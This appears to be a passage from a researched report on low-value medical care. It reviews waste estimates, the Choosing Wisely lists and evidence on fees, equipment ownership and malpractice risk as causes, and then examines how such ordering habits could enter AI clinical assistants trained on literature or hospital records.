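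*Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* examined 824 recommendations from four countries and found only 17 that could be measured with hospital claims. Schwartz left out CT scans for lung clots in patients unlikely to have one, because claims don't record how likely a clot was. The orders that come closest to a pure threshold decision are therefore among the hardest to count.

The measured services may still give some indication of the unmeasured ones, because regions that provided more of one type tended to provide more of others. Correlations averaged 0.33 across five of the six categories (non-cardiac surgery was the exception). Waste was also common everywhere. In a region near the bottom of the range, Medicare spent $227 per patient on these services by the broad rules, more than the $189 gap between that region and one near the top.

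### Where the $76 to $101 billion comes from

The usual figure for the cost of low-value care in the United States is $75.7 to $101.2 billion a year. It comes from *Waste in the US Health Care System* (Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh, 2019), which combined published estimates and converted them to national totals in 2019 dollars. Only $17.2 to $27.9 billion of it is for screening, testing and procedures. The largest part, $44.1 billion, is for overuse of care at the end of life and comes from a single source. The remaining $14.4 to $29.1 billion is for medication, and includes the extra cost of brand-name drugs where a cheaper equivalent would give the patient much the same treatment.

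The testing figure is probably too low. Much of the research covers only Medicare patients, and Shrank and colleagues did not extend those results to people with other insurance. One of their sources, the study by Schwartz, includes whatever doctors typically bill with the service on the same day but none of the follow-up. *Overtreatment in the United States* cites an older Institute of Medicine estimate of about $210 billion for unnecessary services, based partly on how much spending varies from place to place. That method includes services nobody has written a rule for, but it can also count extra care for sicker patients as waste. Two of the three researchers behind the lower figure worked for the insurer Humana, though an insurer would have had more reason to exaggerate the waste than to understate it.

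### What one needless test sets off

*Association of Low-Value Testing With Subsequent Health Care Use and Clinical Outcomes* (Bouck, Calzavara and colleagues, 2020) measured some of the missing follow-up. It studied adults in Ontario who had no record of relevant disease, had an annual check-up between 2012 and 2016, and soon afterwards received a test that guidelines advise against for people like them. The tests were chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and, for women under 21 or over 69, Pap tests for cervical cancer.

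The researchers paired each tested patient with an untested one who had been about equally likely to get the test, based on age, sex, neighbourhood, the doctor's experience and how the doctor was paid. This gave 21,766 pairs for X-rays, 122,843 for ECGs and 14,597 for Pap tests. They then counted how many more tested than untested patients had each kind of follow-up, within 90 days for X-rays and ECGs and 180 days for Pap tests.

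| Test | Extra patients with each kind of follow-up, per 100 tested |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | CT scan 2.0; lung specialist visit 0.9; camera examination of the airways 0.1 |
| ECG | Heart ultrasound 5.5; stress test 4.5; cardiologist visit 1.9; heart catheter 0.15 |
| Pap test | Repeat Pap test 52.8; gynaecologist visit 1.3; close examination of the cervix 0.8 |

For the ECG patients in this study, an extra 5.5 ultrasounds per 100 people comes to about 6,700 ultrasounds, along with about 180 catheters threaded into the hearts of people who had come for a check-up. The repeat Pap figure is doubtful. More than half of the tested women apparently had another test within six months, yet fewer than one extra woman in 100 needed a closer examination. Some of the repeats may be second bills for the same sample.

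Deaths in the following year are a useful check on the matching. Patients who had a chest X-ray were about twice as likely to die as their untested matches (0.21% against 0.11%), and women who had a Pap test were about 40% less likely to die than theirs (0.26% against 0.45%). Neither test could plausibly change the death rate that much in a year. Only 19 people in the X-ray comparison had lung surgery, too few to explain roughly 20 extra deaths. Doctors probably ordered X-rays for people with a cough or a long smoking history missing from the claims data, and the older women who got Pap tests were probably healthier than those who did not. If so, the X-rays caused fewer of the extra CT scans than the table suggests. The ECG comparison is more convincing because deaths were almost equal in the tested and untested groups.

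Blood tests can start a cascade in healthy people by chance alone. Laboratories commonly set a test's normal range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so 5% of healthy people get an abnormal result on each test. If a doctor orders 20 independent tests for a healthy person, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is 23% with five tests and 92% with 50.

Real tests aren't fully independent. For example, two measures of kidney function tend to be abnormal together. This overlap brings the share of healthy people with at least one false flag below 64%, but the average is still one false flag per healthy person for every 20 tests. Doctors also learn to ignore a result just outside the range. An assistant that adds "a few basic bloods" to every plan and then recommends following up each flagged result would create a lot of unnecessary work and worry.

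### How the societies chose their items

The best-known attempt to reduce such care is Choosing Wisely, which the foundation of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) launched with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports in 2012. Nine medical societies each listed five tests or treatments that doctors and patients should question. Another 16 organisations had joined by the time Siwek and Lin published their paper *Choosing Wisely* in 2013. Similar campaigns later started in more than a dozen other countries.

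Daniel Wolfson of the ABIM Foundation says in Healio's *Low-value services within Choosing Wisely often revenue neutral for recommending societies* (2022) that the foundation asked societies to identify services that their own members controlled, that were frequent or costly for patients, and that had good evidence of overuse. He says the societies were asked to think mainly of patient safety and not of their members' revenue.

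Critics suspected that the societies had protected their members' income. Ganguli, Thakore and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal content analysis of the characteristics and expected impact of low-value services*, classified all 626 US recommendations published by March 2021. About 64% concerned services that did not affect members' income, and 33% concerned services that earned them money, according to Healio. The recommendations also leaned toward cheap services. 45% targeted services costing under $200, a share that grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Even so, they judged that 62% of the recommendations named services likely to set off a cascade of further care.

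Zadro, Farey and colleagues (2019), in *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments*, made the accusation more directly. They examined 1,293 recommendations from eight countries, defining income-generating treatments as separately paid procedures, such as surgery. These procedures were the subject of 15.6% of items about treatments that a society's own members provide, compared with 40.4% of items about treatments that others provide. However, 79 of the 98 items on income-generating treatments applied to the society's own members, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that societies mostly aimed this advice at outsiders. The 40.4% figure is high because it represents 19 of only 47 items.

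The accusation fits some societies better than others. In surgical societies, 45.5% of the treatment items concerned income-generating procedures. In medical societies, the share was 9% for items about members' own treatments and 92% for the few items about treatments others provide. But a gap could appear without any self-interest, because physicians mostly prescribe drugs, which this study did not count as income-generating. Settling the matter would require comparing the lists with the low-value services each society left off.

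### What changed doctors' orders

The lists alone seem to have changed little. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* followed 32 services in Medicare from 2014 to 2018 and found only a marginal decline. *Trends in Low-Value Carotid Imaging in the Veterans Health Administration* covers 809,071 scans of the neck arteries between 2007 and 2016. Scans prompted by an abnormal sound in the neck fell modestly, but the fall began before the campaign's advice appeared. Scans before surgery or after fainting showed no significant trend. The Incidental Economist's *I don’t want to be right about Choosing Wisely*, a blog post by a sceptic of the campaign, is similarly pessimistic, based on early private insurance claims for seven of the recommendations. These studies had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that use would otherwise have risen, but a large effect should have been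 visible.

Asking doctors to commit to avoiding low-value care worked somewhat better. *Using Behavioral Economics to Reduce Low-Value Care Among Older Adults* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 81 primary care clinicians and 8,030 patients. The researchers invited clinicians to promise in writing to avoid three things in older patients: very tight blood sugar control with drugs, sedatives for insomnia or anxiety, and blood tests for prostate cancer. Clinics displayed photographs of those who promised, clinicians got weekly emails suggesting alternatives, and patients got leaflets. Clinics started at different times, so each served as its own comparison.

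Patients received one of the targeted services in 20.5% of the months before the programme and 16.0% of the months during it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.97). From a starting rate of 20.5%, that odds ratio means a fall to about 17%, or one needless service avoided for every 28 patient-months. None of the three services fell significantly on its own. Doctors became more likely to reduce or stop diabetes drugs, but not sedatives. The trial tested all parts of the programme together, so the promise may have mattered less than the emails or the leaflets.

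Changing the ordering system is another option. *Low-value medical orders*, a review from March 2026, finds promise in software that suggests an alternative or prompts the doctor for a justification, but warns that doctors tire of alerts. Feedback seems to work better when it gives a doctor specific recommendations about their own orders. In an editorial on the 626 recommendations, quoted by Healio, Latifi and colleagues doubted that better lists would reduce low-value care. They wanted hospitals to remove low-value tests from standard order panels, which would also reduce the false positives from a 20-test panel.

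Any of these measures can mislead. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research*, a review of trials that tried to reduce low-value care, warns that doctors may change the diagnosis they record instead of the treatment they give. A doctor under pressure to stop prescribing antibiotics for bronchitis can write "pneumonia" and keep prescribing them. Total orders can also fall because doctors withhold useful care, so a trial has to count the patients who needed the service and did not get it, or underuse can look like success.

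### What better-informed doctors do

If overuse came mainly from ignorance, a well-informed assistant would greatly reduce it. A July 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* gives some idea of how closely doctors' knowledge is related to overuse. According to HealthDay (2026), Vandergrift and colleagues compared the knowledge test scores of 7,089 general internists with the care of their 898,365 Medicare patients. In a year, 31.0% of patients of the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors received at least one of 25 low-value services, compared with 28.6% of patients of the highest-scoring quarter.

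The difference is statistically significant but small. If every doctor in the bottom quarter performed like those in the top quarter, about 8% fewer of their patients would receive a low-value service. This estimate assumes that knowledge caused the difference, which a cross-sectional study can't show, since doctors who score well may also work in better clinics or see different patients. ABIM runs the test and employs the study's first and senior authors. On the other hand, the claims rules probably counted some appropriate care in both groups as low-value, which would hide part of any real difference.

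The gap was widest for a thyroid hormone test in patients with an underactive thyroid and for prostate cancer blood tests in men of 75 or older. A doctor can avoid either by knowing a simple rule. The gap was only 0.6 percentage points for imaging (13.8% against 13.2%), where the decision takes judgement about symptoms and often a conversation with a patient who wants a scan.

Perhaps the best-informed doctors still overuse care because they are short of time, afraid of lawsuits or unwilling to disappoint people. An AI assistant has none of these problems, so it might turn the same knowledge into better advice. But if it learned what to recommend from what those doctors ordered, it could reproduce their 28.6% even if it had learned every rule. The study doesn't show which is more likely, and neither does a high score on a medical exam, so someone has to check what the assistant recommends.

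### The lists as an answer key

Some tests of AI already use Choosing Wisely items, which have several advantages for this purpose. Doctors wrote them, mostly about their own field, and based them much more on benefit and harm to patients than on price. *How to assess the value of low-value care* cites an analysis of 435 services on the lists in which only 2% of the justifications mentioned cost-effectiveness. Many items also include their own exceptions. The back pain item advises against imaging in the first six weeks unless there are red flags, so a tester can write two cases that differ only in whether the patient has leg weakness and check that the assistant orders the scan only for the patient who does.

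Writing both cases is essential because the lists are one-sided. Of the 1,293 items that Zadro and colleagues studied, 1,210 advise against something, so an assistant that refused every test and treatment would agree with 94% of the items. Only 55 of those 1,210 items name an alternative, so the answer key can rule out a scan but seldom includes what the patient should have had instead.

About 42% of the items use qualified wording such as "don't routinely". This is sensible advice for a clinic, where a doctor may occasionally have a good reason to order the test, but it doesn't settle whether a particular patient should have it. A tester who marks every such order as an error makes the advice stricter than it is. It would be fairer to give the assistant a hundred varied cases, measure how often it orders the test, and have a panel of doctors decide which cases justified it.

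Some Choosing Wisely recommendations have weak support or go out of date. Siwek and Lin list the evidence behind each one, and several, including the advice against routine CT scans for abdominal pain, rest on expert consensus. Their table also advises against inducing labour without a medical reason between 39 and 41 weeks unless the cervix is ready. In 2018 a large US trial, ARRIVE, found that induction at 39 weeks led to fewer caesareans among low-risk first-time mothers. If an assistant offered such a woman an induction today, an answer key based on the 2013 list would mark it wrong, even though the offer is consistent with the newer evidence.

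The lists also can't account for what a patient wants, because each item describes what is best for most people in a situation, whatever their own thresholds for testing. This hardly matters when the expected benefit is close to zero for everyone, as with antibiotics for a cold, and such items work well as an answer key. It matters a good deal for prostate blood tests, where a well-informed man of 70 could reasonably choose either way.

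## Finding the causes: payment, supply and fear of lawsuits

If the best-informed doctors order nearly as much low-value care as the worst-informed, ignorance can't be the main cause. Patients ask for some of this care, but economists have mostly studied other causes, such as what doctors earn from each service, how many beds and scanners a town has, and whether patients can sue.

Supplier-induced demand depends on the doctor's motive as well as on whether the care is needed. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) reviews the evidence using the economist Thomas McGuire's definition, in which doctors steer patients toward care that the doctors themselves don't believe is best for them. A surgeon who sincerely overrates an operation isn't inducing demand, even if the operation pays well. Nor is a doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to have a scan she needs.

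Inducement is hard to identify because the data don't record motives. Suppose one town has two MRI scanners and does 4,000 scans a year, while another town of the same size has four scanners and does 8,000. The owners of the extra machines may be talking people into scans. But the second town may have older and sicker residents, or its hospital may have bought more machines because the queue was too long. The second town may also be scanning the right number of people while the first scans too few.

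### Built beds and filled beds

In 1959 Milton Roemer and Max Shain described this pattern for hospital beds. Among insured patients, places with more beds had more people in hospital, and the idea became known as Roemer's law, "a built bed is a filled bed." *Bed availability and hospital utilization* (Ginsburg, 1983) noted that estimates of the effect ranged from zero to a one-to-one relationship between beds and hospital use. *A Built Bed Is a Filled Bed* (Van Doorslaer and Van Vliet, 1989) observed that the evidence for the law came mainly from studies of whole areas, which have the same problem as the two towns. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that if illness is what fills the beds, limiting their number could deprive people of necessary care.

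Economists tried to solve the problem by looking for features of a place that attract doctors without making its residents ill. In 1978, Victor Fuchs used characteristics such as a city's hotel receipts to predict where surgeons would settle. He estimated that 10% more surgeons per person led to 3% more surgery. In 1994, Dranove and Wehner applied a similar method to obstetricians, and their results implied that a larger supply of obstetricians increased the number of births. Obstetricians can't persuade women to become pregnant, so the method was probably picking up differences between places unrelated to persuasion.

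### What a fee cut does to temptation

A better test needs a prediction that only inducement makes. McGuire and Pauly (1991) built a model of a doctor who wants income but dislikes pushing care on patients. In a simple version, let Y be her income, m the profit on one more service, and i the number of needless services she talks patients into. Let u(Y) be the value she places on her income and c(i) the cost to her of inducing demand, in conscience, effort and reputation. She stops where one more needless service would cost her as much as it earns her:

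m·u′(Y) = c′(i)

Here u′(Y) is the value to her of one more dollar, and c′(i) is how much providing one more needless service bothers her. If she cares enough about her patients, even the first one bothers her too much, and i stays at zero.

A fee cut lowers m, which makes each needless service less tempting (the substitution effect), but it also lowers Y, which makes each dollar matter more (the income effect). Suppose a dollar's value to the doctor is inversely proportional to her income. Her temptation is then m/Y, the profit on one more service as a share of her income. Suppose also that she performs 2,000 services a year at a profit of $100 each, and the insurer then cuts that profit to $80.

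| Doctor's situation | Temptation before | Temptation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her income comes from this service | 100/200,000 | 80/160,000 | None |
| The same, but she repays $100,000 a year on a loan | 100/100,000 | 80/60,000 | Up by a third |
| She does only 200 of these, and earns $180,000 elsewhere | 100/200,000 | 80/196,000 | Down by 18% |

The same cut can therefore increase needless care, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. A shift toward better-paid services doesn't prove inducement either, because doctors with fully informed patients could also offer more of those services. According to Johnson, a better test is a fall in income while fees stay the same, because only a doctor who can influence what patients want would respond by doing more.

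### Fewer babies, more caesareans

The US birth rate fell between 1970 and 1982, which reduced obstetricians' incomes for reasons outside their control. A caesarean paid better than a vaginal delivery. Gruber and Owings (1996) compared states and found that obstetricians performed more caesareans where births fell further. Johnson considers this some of the best evidence for inducement, but by her account the extra caesareans replaced only about 10% of the lost income. Births fell again by about 10% between 1989 and 1996, but caesareans also became less common. The spread of managed care, in which insurers limit what doctors earn from choosing the costlier procedure, may have cancelled the effect.

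When fees change, the volume of care has sometimes moved in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. After Medicare cut chest surgeons' fees in 1990, they performed more bypass operations on both Medicare and private patients and recovered 70% of the lost income, according to a 1998 study by Winnie Yip. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most, as the income effect predicts.

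Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, usually provides a small part of a doctor's income, so the model predicts the opposite response. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, found that Medicaid patients had fewer caesareans where the extra fee for the operation was smaller. They attributed half to three-quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and private patients to fees. But a replication using the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, found that coincident trends explained much of the effect. The remaining effect was an increase of about one percentage point in the caesarean rate for every extra $1,000.

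### When Medicare redrew its map

The broadest evidence on fees comes from a 1997 change to Medicare, which adjusts its fees for local costs. That year it merged its 210 payment areas into 89. Fees rose for doctors in low-cost areas that joined expensive ones, and fell for doctors in the expensive areas, mostly by one or two percent. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) followed the claims of a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. They compared counties whose fees changed with similar counties whose fees did not, and found no sign that care was rising faster before the change in counties where fees later rose.

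They mainly found that 2% higher fees led to 3% more care per patient, with the response taking several years to build up. The long-run estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the estimate for the third and fourth years is firmer. About two-thirds of the response came from elective services such as cataract surgery, which made up only a third of all care. A 1% fee increase led to roughly 4% more of these services. Cancer treatment and dialysis hardly responded, which suggests that doctors' concern for patients limits how much fees affect treatment.

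This contradicts the finding that chest surgeons operated more when their fees fell. The small size of the 1997 changes doesn't explain the difference, because a smaller cut shrinks both the income and substitution effects. The reason may be that a chest surgeon's income depends more on one operation. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest another mechanism, in which higher fees persuade some doctors to invest in equipment that makes each extra service cheap to provide. Those doctors then provide many more services and have little reason to stop when fees fall slightly.

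The results for back pain are more reassuring. Among 475,834 patients, 9% had an MRI of the lower spine within a year of diagnosis, and higher fees hardly changed that share. But with each 1% increase in fees, a scan became about one percentage point more likely to be done by a doctor other than a radiologist. Office visits and physical therapy also increased, while injections and surgery showed no clear change. So a modest fee increase probably wouldn't have led to a scan for the woman in the first section, though it might have led to more appointments.

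Extra care isn't always wasteful. Among heart patients, Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant effect of higher fees on deaths overall. But for patients under 75, each 1% increase in fees was associated with a 0.13 percentage point drop in the chance of dying within four years. For older patients, the estimate was an increase in deaths, though this could easily be chance. Subgroup results are often flukes, but if the result for patients under 75 is real, the lower fees had left some of them with too little care.

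### Doctors who buy a scanner

An MRI scanner is expensive to buy, but each extra scan costs very little, so nearly all of the fee for it is profit. In *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, Baker (2010) studied orthopaedists and neurologists who started billing for their own MRI scans. The data were a 20% sample of Medicare claims from 1999 to 2005, according to *Imaging use and spending climb when docs own MRIs* (Deshchenko, 2010). After orthopaedists began billing for their own scans, the number of scans within 30 days of a patient's first visit rose by about 38%, and spending on other care for their patients also rose.

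Comparing doctors with their own earlier behaviour rules out the possibility that those who bought scanners had always ordered more scans. But a doctor may have bought the machine because her practice was about to change, for instance by taking on more knee injuries. Some of the rise may also reflect better access, since an on-site scanner is convenient and some patients may have had a useful scan they would otherwise have skipped. Claims data don't show how many of the additional scans changed a patient's treatment.

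This is compatible with the flat total for back pain. Doctors other than radiologists provided only 13% of Medicare's MRI scans in the data that Clemens and Gottlieb used, so a large increase among a few new owners might not show up in the national figure.

### Sending the same patient to everyone

Researchers can avoid differences between patients by sending actors to see doctors. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, arranged such visits in China, where hospitals sold drugs and doctors often shared in the proceeds. Lu randomly varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the doctor could expect a share of what the patient spent on drugs.

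The costlier prescriptions depended on both the patient's insurance and the doctor's share of the sale. Lu found that doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. A doctor might choose a costlier drug for an insured patient out of kindness, because it works better and the patient can afford it, but a kind doctor would do so whether or not she earned anything from the sale. Lu found that self-interest explained most of the difference. Insurance makes such prescribing easier because the patient has less reason to object to the price.

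Removing one source of profit can shift excess spending elsewhere. When Chinese authorities required doctors to lower the share of spending that went on drugs, doctors prescribed less but increased other spending, so the total did not change. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) found this shift only among insured patients. An auditor who counted only prescriptions would have missed it and judged the policy a success.

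A study of Swiss dentists gives clearer evidence of overtreatment because the researchers knew the patient needed no treatment. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient to 180 dentists. (A credence good is a service whose value the buyer can't judge even afterwards.) The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, describes him as a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a tooth and checking it again in a year, but 28% of the dentists (about 50) recommended treatment he didn't need.

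A dentist can recommend a needless filling out of caution or by misreading an X-ray, so the 28% isn't all inducement. However, dentists who could offer an appointment sooner, and so presumably had idle time, recommended overtreatment significantly more often. Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't assign waiting times at random, and a bad dentist might have both short queues and poor judgement. They did vary how well-off the patient appeared. In ordinary visits, he received fewer needless recommendations when he seemed better off, which honest misreading of an X-ray doesn't explain. Perhaps dentists expected a richer patient to know more or to get a second opinion.

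Doctors are about the best-informed patients there are. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that mothers who were physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers who were not. Only a quarter of that gap came from physicians choosing different hospitals and doctors. Older studies of surgery conflict. A US study from 1974 found that physicians' families had at least as much surgery as other professionals' families, while a Swiss survey from 1993 found that ordinary people were a third more likely than physicians and their relatives to have one of seven major operations. Doctors differ from other people in health, income and what they pay for care, and the surveys could adjust for only some of these differences.

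### Patients who can't sue

Doctors may also order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. This may work, since doctors who spend more are sued less. A review also titled *Defensive Medicine* cites hospital data in which doctors with high costs per stay (about $39,000) had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors with low costs (about $20,000).

Surveys suggest that defensive medicine is widespread, but they may overstate it. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72% of the US neurosurgeons who responded said they ordered imaging purely to reduce their legal risk. Doctors who want limits on lawsuits have a reason to give that answer, and the 72% could include surgeons who do it twice a year as well as those who do it daily.

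The US military offers a much better test. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice. They can sue if they go to a civilian hospital, and their families can sue in either place. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) took the difference in care between active-duty patients on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places. This removes the effect of other differences between bases and civilian hospitals, so what remains should be the effect of immunity, provided that bases don't treat soldiers differently from their families for some other reason. They also studied base hospital closures, which forced many soldiers to move from care they couldn't sue over to care they could.

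By both methods, spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when the patient couldn't sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, adds that the records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Their rates of death and readmission were no worse. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive, and these measures are coarse enough that they could fail to detect a rare but serious missed diagnosis.

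For a study of testing habits, the 22% matters more than the 5%. Tests are a small part of a hospital bill, so defensive medicine can distort testing badly without adding much to the total cost. This fits the estimate in the review that cites the hospital data, which puts defensive medicine at about 2.8% of US health spending in 2008, or $55 billion. Other estimates go as high as $300 billion.

Military doctors are more often salaried than other doctors, so they gain less from ordering an extra test, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. Either difference could change the effect elsewhere. The 5% estimate may also be too low, because doctors who trained among colleagues worried about lawsuits could keep ordering the same tests after the worry is gone.

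Fear of lawsuits can also reduce care. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* calls doctors' refusal to perform high-risk procedures "negative defensive medicine". Johnson cites a 2008 study by Currie and MacLeod in which legal pressure increased diagnostic testing but reduced caesareans.

### When doing less pays

The discussion of payment so far assumes that doctors earn more by doing more. Under capitation, a doctor receives a fixed sum for each patient, whatever care the patient gets, so each service uses up the doctor's own money or time. In the model, m becomes negative, and doctors are tempted to talk patients out of care. In studies that Johnson reviews, doctors under capitation spent less time with patients and provided less care to each. Doctors on a salary, or with bonuses tied to how much care they provided, also seemed to respond to their incentives.

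Those studies can't show which patients got the wrong amount of care. If capitated doctors order six scans where others order twelve, the right number could be six, twelve or anything else. NCPA's *How Much do Financial Incentives Matter to Physicians?*, a blog post from a US think tank, describes a laboratory experiment that avoids this problem because the experimenters set the best amount of care for each imaginary patient in advance. When paid a fee for each service, participants gave too much care to patients in good or intermediate health. When paid by capitation, they gave too little to patients in intermediate or poor health. Participants couldn't harm a real patient, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic, but the direction is worrying because capitation left the people who most needed care with too little.

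### What the records keep

Medical records include what doctors ordered but seldom why. If a doctor who owns a scanner orders one scan to pay off the machine and another because she suspects a tumour, the two look the same in the records, and her notes will give a medical reason for both. So any of these causes can affect the records a model learns from, if it changed enough orders.

Defensive medicine probably affects medical records the most. The neurosurgeon survey argues that defensive habits become standard practice over time, citing MRI for back pain as its example. By then, a doctor who has never worried about a lawsuit orders the scan because everyone does, and a model trained on the records could not detect that the habit began as legal protection.

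Fees and ownership also affect what a model learns from medical records, but less clearly. Suppose half the records come from clinics that earn from scans and order twelve per 100 patients, and half from capitated clinics that order six. A model that can't tell them apart will learn a rate of nine, which might be about right, but only by luck. If the records identify the insurer, the model could learn both habits and apply each to the matching patients. It could learn the pattern Lu found in the same way, and suggest costlier drugs to insured people even when nobody profits from the sale. The effect of capitation is harder to notice because it consists of missing orders, and a record with no scan looks the same whether the patient didn't need one or the doctor was saving money.

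A model trained on medical records can't inherit a doctor's response to her current situation. The Swiss dentists' empty appointment books aren't in their patients' files, so a model trained on those files might recommend too many fillings but wouldn't recommend more of them on a slow afternoon. It has no loan to repay and no income that a fee cut could reduce. Today's fees, idle scanners and legal worries can affect its advice only through the instructions, training or information supplied by whoever runs it.

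This suggests a test similar to Lu's, in which the patient and the model stay the same but what the organisation running the model stands to gain is changed. Any excess testing that changes as a result came from the organisation, and the rest probably came from the records. The two sources are hard to separate if an organisation trains the model on its own past orders, because those records also reflect its old incentives.

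## Tracing how the habit could enter a model

An AI assistant first learns to predict text, then its developers may train it on medical records, and later they adjust it by grading its answers. Each stage could bias it toward recommending too much care or too little. Even a model with no learned bias could recommend too many tests, because it has less information about the patient than a doctor in the room does.

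### What a model reads

Language models learn from text that includes guidelines against early scans for back pain, the Choosing Wisely lists and many articles criticising overuse. That text also includes case reports, which doctors publish mostly because the diagnosis was rare or surprising. Doctors rarely write up headaches that went away, but a typical case report describes a patient with an ordinary headache whose doctor orders one more scan and finds a tumour.

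Suppose one headache in 10,000 comes from a tumour, and doctors publish every tumour case but only one in 1,000 of the other headaches. The literature would contain about ten ordinary headaches for each tumour. A reader who took the published cases as typical would put the risk of a tumour at about 9%, when it is actually 0.01%. That estimate is far above the 1.6% testing threshold in the first section's example.

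The idea that this happens to language models is conjecture. Their training text also states how rare brain tumours are, and a model can learn that as well as the case reports. But it might give the correct rate when asked and still write a plan that resembles a case report. To find out, someone could train the same model twice, once with the case reports and once without, and compare the tests the two versions recommend.

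### Copying what doctors ordered

Some models learn directly from hospital orders. Chen and Altman (2015), in *Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records for Clinical Order Recommendations*, asked whether such a model captures the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob. Their system suggests orders the way an online shop suggests products that other customers bought. It learned associations among 811 kinds of order from more than 19,000 patients at Stanford Hospital, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Research in Progress (RIP)* (2015), the abstract of a talk on the project.

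The researchers compared the system's suggestions with national guidelines for three conditions. Given one order that the guideline mentioned and one that it didn't, the system ranked the guideline's order higher 89% of the time for chest pain, 95% for bleeding in the gut and 83% for pneumonia. Ranking orders by frequency gave 73% to 76%, and using the hospital's own checklists gave 73% to 81%.

These results favour the wisdom of the crowd, but they only measure how well items are ranked. A doctor could rank every item perfectly and still order the top thirty for a patient who needed ten. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a plain-language summary of the work, leaves Chen and Altman's question open.

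Newer systems have the same limitation. *ClinicNet* uses a neural network to predict what a clinician will order. *One Score, Two Speeds* (2025) ranks possible orders by how well they match the ones doctors signed. It acknowledges that signed orders may reflect local habits and that matching them doesn't measure benefit to patients.

*CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on hospital records to write complete orders. On one set of test cases, the model reproduced on average 52% of the recorded orders, but only 27% of its own orders matched the record, which suggests that it proposed roughly two orders for each one the doctors placed. Comparing the extra orders with the record can't show whether they were needless or were good ideas that the doctors missed.

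### When copying shrinks or enlarges a habit

Suppose doctors order a useless test in 20% of visits by similar patients. A model that samples from their behaviour will also order it in 20% of visits, while a model that always makes the majority choice will never order it. If doctors order the test in 60% of visits, the second model will order it every time.

Many language models run between these extremes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the more likely choice. At a temperature of one half, for example, the model squares the odds.

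| Doctors who order the test | Sampling | Sampling with squared odds | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Copying can therefore weaken or strengthen good habits as well as biases. If only 40% of doctors remember to order a test that the patient needs, a model that follows the majority will never recommend it.

*Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* offers a parallel. It pooled prescribers' survey answers in simulated groups of three to 19 and found that pooling can bring their choices closer to guidelines. But following the majority should make choices worse wherever most prescribers share the same mistake.

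The example also assumes that doctors order the useless test more or less at random. If they instead order it for exactly the one patient in five who asks for it, and their notes mention the request, a majority rule will select those same patients, so the overall rate will stay at 20%.

Models trained on medical records can reproduce doctors' ordering habits. *TWICE* (2026), a model of intensive-care records, samples possible futures for a patient under usual care, including the doctors' orders. After an abnormal result such as high potassium, its samples predicted six kinds of order about as well as a conventional statistical model did. It is less clear how much this finding matters for general chatbots, whose training data probably includes few private hospital records.

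### Labels that stand in for need

Developers can train a model to predict something other than orders, but they can often measure only a proxy for what they care about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The program predicted cost well, but Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had received less care. As a result, it missed people who needed help. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

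A doctor's order can also be a misleading proxy. *Behind the paper* gives the example of troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. Doctors order it when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can predict heart attacks well from the order alone. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, models given only the charges from a patient's first day in hospital ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 89% of the time, which was close to the performance of models given full records.

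So doctors' actions alone can predict these outcomes well. An assistant that relied on those actions would recommend more care for patients whose doctors were already worried, and would be little help to patients whose doctors had missed something. Nobody can tell from a model's accuracy alone whether it relies on doctors' actions.

### The patients nobody tested

Obermeyer's slides on his work with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, report that up to 90% of emergency tests for blocked heart arteries are wasted, while missed heart attacks are still a top malpractice claim. In 2022 the two published a study of these tests, in which they trained a model to predict from a patient's records whether a test would find a blockage that needed treatment.

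Their main difficulty was that only tested patients have a test result, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with vague symptoms. Doctors test the 200 who look worst and find 20 blockages, while 16 people with blockages go home untested. The true rate of blockages is 3.6%. A model trained only on tested patients would learn a rate of 10% and recommend far too many tests if it applied that rate to everyone. A model that counted untested patients as healthy would learn a rate of 2% and also learn that people like those 16 don't need a test.

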